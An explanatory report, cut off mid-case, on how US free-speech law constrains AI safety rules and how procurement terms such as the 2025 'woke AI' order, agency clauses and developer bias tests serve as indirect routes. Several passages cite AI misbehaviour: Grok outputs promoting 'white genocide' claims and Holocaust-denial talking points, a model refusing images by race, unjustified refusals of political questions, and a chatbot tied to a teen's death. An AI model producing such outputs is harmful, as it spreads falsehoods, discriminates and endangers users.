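# Government procurement conditions and informal pressure as routes around speech limits on AI

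## Why rules on AI raise free-speech questions, and the three roles of government

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress, federal agencies and the states from abridging the freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as individuals. In the past few years, several states have passed laws that require AI developers to publish information about their models, and some also limit what a chatbot may say. These laws are direct mandates, which apply to developers whether or not they do business with the government. They can be challenged in court as restrictions on speech.

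Besides regulating AI directly, government can set procurement conditions, refusing to buy models that do not meet its terms. Its officials can also press a developer to act without ordering it to, which lawyers call jawboning. Whether either route is worth taking for safety rules depends on how great the obstacles to direct regulation are.

### How courts test a law that touches speech

Judges first classify a law that restricts speech, and the classification often decides the case. The main distinction is between content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeaker noise, and content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually fails to do so.

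A law that makes someone speak gets the same treatment as one that silences them, because a forced message changes what the speaker would otherwise have said. Lawyers call this compelled speech. The large exception is commerce, where the tests are milder. The opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, sets out the scale:

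| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules, and compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny (for commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test) | Commercial speech, at its core speech that proposes a transaction | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without reaching further than necessary |
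| *Zauderer* test | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Little more than a reasonable relation between the disclosure and the state's interest |

Courts also apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are government bars on speech before it is made or published. In 1971 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

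Free-speech limits apply less strictly to laws that regulate conduct. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government's reason for protecting the cards was unrelated to his message. Such a law can incidentally burden speech and still survive an intermediate test. So the test for a rule about an AI model depends largely on whether the rule regulates speech at all.

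### Whether a model's output is speech

A large language model generates text in response to a user's request, and nobody at the company writes or approves the reply. The company does shape the model's replies through the training data it selects, the further training it gives, the standing instructions it places before each conversation, and the filters it applies to the output. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, contends in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that those choices are themselves protected expression.

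The Supreme Court has not ruled on that claim. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms moderate their users' posts. According to Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*, the Court treated selecting, ordering and ranking other people's posts as expression. It unanimously sent both cases back for closer analysis without a final ruling on either law, as Goldman (2024) notes in the Cato Institute's review of the term.

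The scope of *Moody* is disputed. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online...* (McBrien 2024) reads it as covering only curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who supplied the fifth vote for that part of the ruling, wrote separately to ask whether moderation by AI is expressive at all, a question the law firm Perkins Coie flags as one to watch. On that narrow reading, a developer's written policy on what its model must refuse would have a fair claim to protection, since people wrote it and trained the model to follow it. The claim is weaker for the model's ordinary replies, which no one at the company chose.

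A trial court faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who, according to the complaint, had become addicted to a companion chatbot. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go forward. Courthouse News quotes her as saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether chatbot output is speech, although some readers took the order as a holding that it is not. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points to the heading of that part of the order, where she said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage".

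In the other half of the order, which has drawn less notice but may matter more, Conway found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports. If other courts agree, a developer can challenge a rule on its model's output even if the words belong to no speaker. No appeals court will review the order, because the parties settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. In *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), the law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts the order with a Georgia state court's earlier suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

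Legal scholars have mostly leaned toward protecting AI output as speech, but the law professor Peter Salib disagrees. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, warns that under the usual view the safety laws most likely to avert a catastrophe "would struggle" in court. He places the outputs of complex generative models in less protected categories, which would give lawmakers wide but not unlimited room to regulate. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the output is speech and that treating it that way is better than letting the government decide what answers a model may give.

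Plaintiffs have meanwhile avoided the free-speech question by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge held that *Moody* had not addressed liability for harm caused by a platform's design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. OpenAI faces a similar argument in Florida, where it asked a federal court in October 2026 to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's position that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

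### Laws that force a company to report

Disclosure laws avoid the question of whether AI output is a company's speech, because a report that the company must write plainly is its speech. Courts must still choose which First Amendment test to apply, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled on that more than once.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a 2022 California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to report whether and how it defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories, and how it had acted on posts in those categories. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for errors and omissions. The trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosures and applied the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that a company's existing terms of service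 might be commercial speech, but its opinions about what counts as hate speech are not, so a law that compels a company to disclose those opinions must pass strict scrutiny. California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. The court replied that even if customers cared about the political affiliations of a company's managers, a law forcing the company to publish them would not regulate only commercial speech.

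In November 2026 the same court drew a finer distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the state require figures on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, because these are facts that bear on investment and the company need not endorse any policy. The panel found that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to publish an assessment of their climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel objected to the risk assessment because it forces companies to make predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments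 on a politically contested subject, within a framework that the state prescribes. All of these rulings are preliminary, and the full case is still to come.

The first AI transparency law to reach that court is California's AB 2013, which makes developers post a "high-level summary" of their training data on twelve topics, including its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block it. His cautious opinion, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

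At the appeal hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A broad win for xAI could reach beyond training data and undermine three safety statutes, California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind only the federal courts in its own nine states, though judges in New York and Chicago would read it.

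### Three safety requirements as direct mandates

Three sample requirements make these tests concrete, and they serve as a measure for the indirect routes as well. Suppose a law told every developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models existing at a given time, to do the following:

- (a) test the model for dangerous capabilities before release;
- (b) publish a safety report;
- (c) make the model refuse requests for instructions on building mass-casualty weapons.

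Requirement (a) is the safest of the three, and many lawyers think it would survive a First Amendment challenge because it regulates conduct. It requires developers to do something in the laboratory, much as a crash-test rule does with carmakers, and leaves them free to say what they like. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* examined this question in 2024 in relation to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of new frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on it.

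The free-speech problem would begin if the law also barred a model's release until an agency approved the results. That would be a licensing requirement, which looks like a prior restraint if the model counts as speech. A developer would have to show that what it wants to release is expression. That is easier to argue for source code, which people write and read, than for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

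How vulnerable (b) is to a free-speech challenge depends on what the report must contain. A list of the tests a developer ran, with the scores, resembles the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed. A written assessment of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and whether the safeguards are good enough, is closer to the climate-risk assessments that the court did not allow. Existing laws require some of each. SB 53, according to Lawfare, requires published safety frameworks as well as disclosures about risk assessment and mitigation. A state could argue that the developer is describing its own product to the people who use it, which is closer to a warning label than to a view on climate policy. That argument is reasonable, but no appeals court has ruled on it yet. One reason the risk reports failed in *Sanchez* was that California could have regulated emissions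 directly. A judge might similarly ask why a state requires written assessments of dangerous capabilities when it could require the tests.

On its face, (c) is a content-based rule because it names a subject and forbids the model to discuss it in a certain way. A state could defend it by arguing that such instructions fall outside the First Amendment. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, notes that the law may punish chatbot output that belongs to an unprotected category, such as defamation. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to build a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student does. A model answering a stranger's question seldom meets either condition, and courts have been reluctant to punish publishers merely for publishing dangerous information. FIRE's *How does the First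 Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a Ninth Circuit case in which the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was not liable for errors that led two readers to lose their livers.

That leaves strict scrutiny, which (c) might pass. Preventing a massacre is clearly a compelling interest, and in 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The dispute would be over where the rule draws its limits, since a model that refuses everything near the subject also refuses chemistry students and Cold War historians. FIRE already criticizes as vague California's SB 1119, which will restrict what companion chatbots may say to minors from July 2027. A tightly drawn version of (c) has a decent chance of passing, but a loose one would probably fail.

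### Regulator, buyer, persuader

All of this law concerns government as a regulator, which commands and punishes. Different rules apply to the same three requirements when government acts in another role.

As a buyer, government may largely choose what it pays for. Lawfare's *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* traces this freedom to the doctrine that government may choose its own message when it speaks, and to *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which let it fund family planning services while refusing money to those that discussed abortion. An agency that orders a model with requirement (c) built in is writing a product specification, as any corporate customer might. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, however, government may not use a contract to make a company give up its speech rights in general, even though it need not offer the contract at all. A developer that cannot afford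 to build separate models for the government and the public will argue that the specification forces it to give up those rights.

When government acts as a persuader, it speaks for itself and may urge a company to do almost anything, but it may not coerce. The Supreme Court confirmed that limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Americans for Prosperity's *Free speech on the docket* (2024) recounts that in the same term, however, the Court dismissed a suit over officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not tie a particular threat to a particular removal. A developer that publishes a safety report because the White House asked for one has no statute to challenge, so to win in court it would have to show that the request carried a threat.

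## The 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and how it is enforced

Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025, uses the federal government's role as a buyer to influence what AI models say. It tells agencies which large language models they may buy. A company takes on obligations only when it signs a contract with an agency, so the order's effect depends on the terms that agencies write and on whether they enforce them.

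### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins by criticizing "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It cites three unnamed models as evidence. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings, in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

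The same opening section concedes that government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but says that when it buys models it must avoid those that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. This distinction fits the case law. A statute requiring every chatbot to give politically neutral answers would be content-based and would probably fail strict scrutiny. A limit on purchases avoids that test, though this particular condition could still be unconstitutional.

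Agency heads may buy only models whose developers followed the two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily find out about them.

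The neutrality principle's ban on encoding judgments covers only those a developer encodes intentionally, so a slant that the model picked up from its training data, without anyone deciding on it, does not breach the ban. A developer may also encode a judgment deliberately if it does so openly. The order tells the White House to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the specifications for how the model should behave, its evaluations or other relevant documents. The order offers no such alternative for the truth-seeking principle.

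Other instructions soften the order further. The White House guidance had to account for technical limitations, let vendors comply in different ways and, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights. It also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that covers computer systems for intelligence, military operations and similar work.

The order requires each new contract for a language model to make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract because the vendor did not comply after a reasonable period to fix the problem. The order does not define these costs. They would presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems, and perhaps moving to a replacement. If an agency has connected the model to its case files and staff software, the costs could exceed everything the vendor earned from the contract.

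Only the government can impose that penalty. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so a competitor or citizen who thinks an agency has bought a biased model cannot sue based on the order alone.

### From the order to the contract

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04), on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline. The memo repeats the order's two principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI", so it names no particular ideology.

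The memo covers every language model that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it, and it turns the principles mostly into a list of documents:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase | The acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards, which summarize training, known risks and test scores; user guides; a way for users to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles |
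| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | System prompts; the types of output that safety filters restrict; results and methods of bias evaluations; testing for biased outputs; training done outside the United States; changes that a reseller made to the model |
| What the vendor normally keeps | Model weights and other sensitive technical data |

Most large developers already publish the documents in the first row. The system prompt, which the order lists first among the ways to comply, appears only in the second row. Weights are protected from disclosure only "where practicable", so an agency with a strong reason could still ask for them.

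At the enhanced level, an agency may ask about any change the vendor made to comply with regulation by a government other than the federal one. This question has little to do with political bias. It most obviously applies to foreign governments, but the wording also covers US states, so a developer that altered its model to satisfy a California safety law could have to report the change to a federal customer.

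Agencies must write the relevant requirements into the contract as "material" to the vendor's eligibility and payment. A material term is important enough that breaking it can justify ending the contract. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. A vendor that certified its model as compliant while knowing it was not could face a lawsuit under the Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists that risk, along with suspension or debarment from federal contracting, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

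The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The memo encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to. It exempts models under free, open-source licenses and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The order has no expiry date, so if the memo lapses, agencies would still have to buy neutral models but would have no White House instructions on how to do it.

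### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to the department's contracting officers, shows how the department turned the principles into contract terms. It applies when AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. Management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories, are exempt for now because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

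The attached clause is stricter on neutrality than the order. A contractor must ensure that, by default, its system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The order covers only slant that the developer intended, but the clause covers how the model behaves, so an unintended slant would also be a breach. The clause also lacks the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find out about. A vendor that published a contested instruction in its system prompt would satisfy the order but could still breach the contract.

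The clause also sets out how the department will check. The contractor must:

- run and update documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, on test sets that the government approves;
- fix any material bias that the government finds, at no extra cost;
- verify every year that the system still complies;
- give advance written notice of material changes to training data, safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the outputs.

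If the contractor falls short, the department sends a written notice and sets a period for correction. After that it may withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or terminate the contract. The clause does not charge the vendor for decommissioning, although the executive order directs agencies to include that term as far as the law allows. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, included it in September 2026 but capped the vendor's liability at 25% of the value of the order placed, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

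Several of the Energy Department's terms would also work as safety requirements. On request, a contractor must describe its red-teaming before deployment (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful or faulty outputs) and its monitoring afterwards. It must also document the system's known risks. These disclosures come close to a safety report, the second of the three sample requirements, and include the risk descriptions that a state might struggle to compel by statute. However, they go to one customer, and the clause does not require anyone to publish them.

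The Pentagon was slower to act, and its guidance to buyers is dated October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates, one for choosing which documents to request, one for the solicitation and one for the contract. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but the armed services may adapt the wording to each purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles, and the guidance also covers subcontractors.

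### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public report of an agency refusing or ending a contract under the order. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 came from a separate dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Many contracts are too new for a dispute to have concluded, and if an agency quietly chose another vendor, there would be no public record of it.

The clearest test of the order so far is a complaint about xAI's model, Grok. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) recounts that a coalition including her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited outputs that promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated the talking points of Holocaust deniers. If the truth-seeking principle applies to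 any outputs, it should apply to these. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok writes that the administration had imposed none as of March 2026. It had expanded its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million military and civilian staff.

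Hickok attributes the weak enforcement partly to the memo's design. Vendors evaluate their own models, and the memo does not repeat an earlier requirement for independent evaluation. Vendors must provide a feedback channel, but it sends users' complaints to the company that made the model. The memo separately requires agencies to collect reports from their own staff, which partly answers this criticism, but the public cannot see those reports either. Hickok also objects that most major developers already had contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable.

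The low prices of those early contracts weaken the penalties further, because a company loses almost nothing when an agency withholds payment. By Hickok's account, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI's contract, which ran until August 2026, cost $1. Charging a company for decommissioning or denying it later, larger contracts could hurt it, but no agency seems to have tried either.

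### The developers' own tests for political bias

Any effect of the order is more likely to show in how developers train and test their models. Two developers published evaluations of political bias within four months of the signing.

OpenAI published its test on October 9, 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn mainly from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Researchers wrote five versions of the question on each topic, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. One question on the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged version calls migration an invasion and asks why the military has not stopped it. A second model, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, then scored the answers from 0 to 1, where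 1 is very biased, on five types of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing political questions without good reason.

GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst results were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral questions produced little bias, charged questions produced a moderate amount, and strongly charged liberal questions produced the most. Even the sample answers that the researchers wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so that figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

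The test Anthropic released on November 13 instead mainly measures even-handedness, meaning whether a model helps both political sides with similar depth and evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Two other measures record how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

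| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

To check for bias in grading its own product, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample. GPT-5 and the original grader agreed on 92% of individual judgments, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

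The set-up is a bigger problem than the grader. Anthropic tested its own models with its consumer app's system prompt, recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the scores. Customers who build on Claude through Anthropic's API do not have to follow the app's standards on politics, so an agency that buys access that way may get a model that behaves differently from the one that scored 94% or 95%.

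Neither company's post mentions the order, and some of the work predates it, although the press credited the order for both publications. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) set OpenAI's results beside the order and said it had been unclear how companies could comply. Anthropic has trained its models on traits such as discussing politics objectively since early 2024, and has reported bias tests for each new model since February 2025, five months before the signing. *Fortune* corrected its article *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) because the first version got the timing and motive of that training wrong. OpenAI described its test as the result of months of effort, which could have begun before or after July.

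The order may still have influenced when the companies published and how much. Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and by November the company was rebutting what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". The companies may also have influenced the government. In its December memo, the budget office gave a test with pairs of prompts on political topics as its example of a bias evaluation. Anthropic had been using that method since February.

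### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

On the day of the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends. The companies' tests support that description of the standard. Anthropic acknowledged that experts have not agreed on what counts as political bias or how to test for it. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, whereas Anthropic reports refusals separately. Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but Hickok's coalition considered Grok neither objective nor neutral. Both assessments could be right, since a model can help liberals and conservatives equally well and still spread falsehoods about the Holocaust.

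The two principles can also conflict. The Energy Department's clause forbids default answers that disadvantage "any" viewpoint, but an accurate answer about whether people are warming the climate disadvantages the view that they are not. Agencies could sensibly read the clause as not covering settled facts, but then an official would have to decide which facts are settled.

That discretion worries critics who consider the order partisan. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the rule asks companies to conform to the administration's own positions on subjects such as climate change, gender and discrimination. The order's text supports that reading, since it names a single ideology and lists systemic racism, which social scientists study empirically, among that ideology's tenets. The center expects companies to respond by blocking sensitive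 topics or training models on slanted sources, and warns that the changes would reach the public because students and federal employees use the same models. It also acknowledges that companies might advertise their neutrality but change little.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups raised a similar objection with the General Services Administration in August. The agency's draft would have let the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance, while leaving terms such as "objectivity" undefined. The agency dropped most of the neutrality language the next month. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, said the change reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions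 clause*).

Defenders can reply that a vendor can satisfy the rule by disclosure, so nobody has to measure neutrality. Crowell & Moring points out that the memo bars no particular model and only requires agencies to ask how a model was built and tested, which many developers already make public. The reply is strong as far as the memo goes, because a company that believes its model should decline to give opinions on abortion, for example, can write that into a published system prompt and still sell the model to the government.

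It works less well for the contracts. Disclosure does not satisfy the truth-seeking principle, and the Energy Department's clause makes the model's behavior a condition of payment, regardless of what the vendor has disclosed. An agency may also use the disclosed documents to choose between competing bids if it announces this in advance, so a vendor can lose a sale because of what it disclosed. A vendor that loses a bid this way would have trouble showing that its political judgments were the reason.

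## When the government may attach speech conditions to a contract

No court appears to have ruled on the neutrality order. A vendor challenging it would have to argue from older decisions, most of them about grants to clinics, charities and broadcasters. *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment* (Edwards, 2025) explains that the unconstitutional conditions doctrine is based on the principle that government may not obtain indirectly what the First Amendment stops it from ordering outright.

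Courts do not apply that principle literally, because every purchase comes with conditions. If they did, it would invalidate the neutrality order, since Congress almost certainly could not order every chatbot to be neutral. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), by the law professors Huberfeld and Lawrence, gives the example of a contract for ten gunboats, which pays only a bidder that builds gunboats. It is hard to distinguish that kind of condition from one that uses the money to control what the recipient says outside the contract.

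### Paying for one message and not another

The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Rust v. Sullivan*. Federal law gives grants to family planning clinics but bars the money from programs "where abortion is a method of family planning". In 1988 the health department issued regulations that stopped staff in the funded projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Clinics also had to keep those projects physically and financially separate from any abortion work. Grant recipients sued, arguing that the rules discriminated by viewpoint because staff had to give patients information that promoted childbirth but could not discuss abortion.

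The Court upheld the regulations. The majority reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding its opposite. Otherwise, when Congress set up a National Endowment for Democracy to encourage democratic principles abroad, it would also have had to fund the promotion of communism and fascism. The rules also applied only to the funded project, not to the organization that ran it. A clinic could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights if it kept that work separate from the project, and its staff could say what they liked off duty.

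The Supreme Court relied on two earlier rulings to explain why that separation mattered. In 1983 it had let Congress bar charities from lobbying with tax-deductible donations, because a charity could set up a separate affiliate to lobby. In 1984 it had struck down a law that barred public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials. A station that got 1% of its income from those grants could not editorialize even with private money, and the law gave it no way to keep the grant money and private money apart.

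### Limits on the government's control

Ten years after *Rust*, the Supreme Court found a limit to it in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). The case concerned a corporation that Congress created in 1974 to pay for lawyers for poor people in civil cases. In 1996 Congress barred the groups the corporation funds from challenging existing welfare law. Their lawyers could argue that an agency had misread a statute but not that the statute was unconstitutional, and they had to withdraw if that question came up partway through a case. At oral argument, the corporation's side acknowledged that if a judge asked one of these lawyers about a constitutional problem, the lawyer could not answer.

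The Court struck the restriction down by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion treated *Rust* as a case in which the government had used clinic doctors to deliver its own message. It reasoned that a legal aid lawyer speaks for a client, often against the government, and that the restriction distorted the work of the courts, which depend on lawyers to raise every serious argument. A poor client who lost a lawyer this way was unlikely to find another, whereas a patient in *Rust* could get abortion advice somewhere else. Kennedy warned that the government cannot save every condition by calling it part of the program's definition, because that would reduce the First Amendment to "a simple semantic exercise".

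Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that doctors owe professional duties to their patients, just as lawyers do to their clients. If a doctor's confidential advice counts as government speech, he wrote, it is hard to imagine subsidized speech that would not. This fair objection leaves the boundary between the government's message and private speech uncertain.

The clearest ruling against a speech condition is the Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). A 2003 law authorized billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, much of it through private groups. The groups could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Some wanted to stay neutral because they feared that such a policy would alienate some host governments, make it harder to work with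 prostitutes, and force them to censor their privately funded discussions.

The Court struck down the pledge, 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may specify the activities it wants to pay for but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the program. The spending ban already barred groups from using federal money to promote prostitution, so the pledge had to do something more. A group cannot oppose prostitution while it spends federal money and claim neutrality the rest of the time, so the pledge controlled all of its speech. The government suggested that the groups could express other views through affiliates. Roberts answered that a truly separate affiliate would not be expressing the group's own beliefs, and that a closely linked one would make the group look hypocritical.

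Roberts accepted that a group that dislikes the terms can usually turn down the money. One of his examples, a 2003 case about internet filters in public libraries, is the nearest precedent for a rule on what an AI model must refuse. Congress had required libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filtering software, and the libraries claimed that this violated their speech rights. The Court rejected the claim, and its lead opinion, which did not have a majority, said that libraries could offer unfiltered access without federal help.

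These rights also depend on who the recipient is. In 2020 the Court let the government impose the prostitution pledge on the groups' foreign affiliates because those affiliates have no First Amendment rights, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). A foreign AI company selling to a US agency from abroad might be unable to rely on these cases.

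The decisions suggest a working test for AI contracts, which is whether a term describes the product the government is buying or reaches the seller's other products and its own speech. Courts have trouble applying this distinction. Roberts himself called the line "hardly clear", and the doctrine is "confusing and even incoherent", according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment*. Blocher, in *New Problems for Subsidized Speech*, finds the distinction appealing but thinks it runs into some of the problems courts have had with public forums, which are government property where people have a right to speak.

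### Contractors who lose work because of their views

The government can use even a term that only describes the product as a pretext for punishing a company. The Supreme Court considered when the government may punish contractors in two 1996 cases.

In the Supreme Court case *Board of County Commissioners, Wabaunsee County, Kansas v. Umbehr* (1996), Umbehr hauled trash for the county and often criticized its commissioners, at their meetings and in local newspapers, over landfill fees and alleged breaches of the state's open meetings law. In 1991 they voted 2–1 to end his contract. The county argued that contractors had no protection against losing a contract over their speech, while Umbehr argued that the county should have to pass strict scrutiny.

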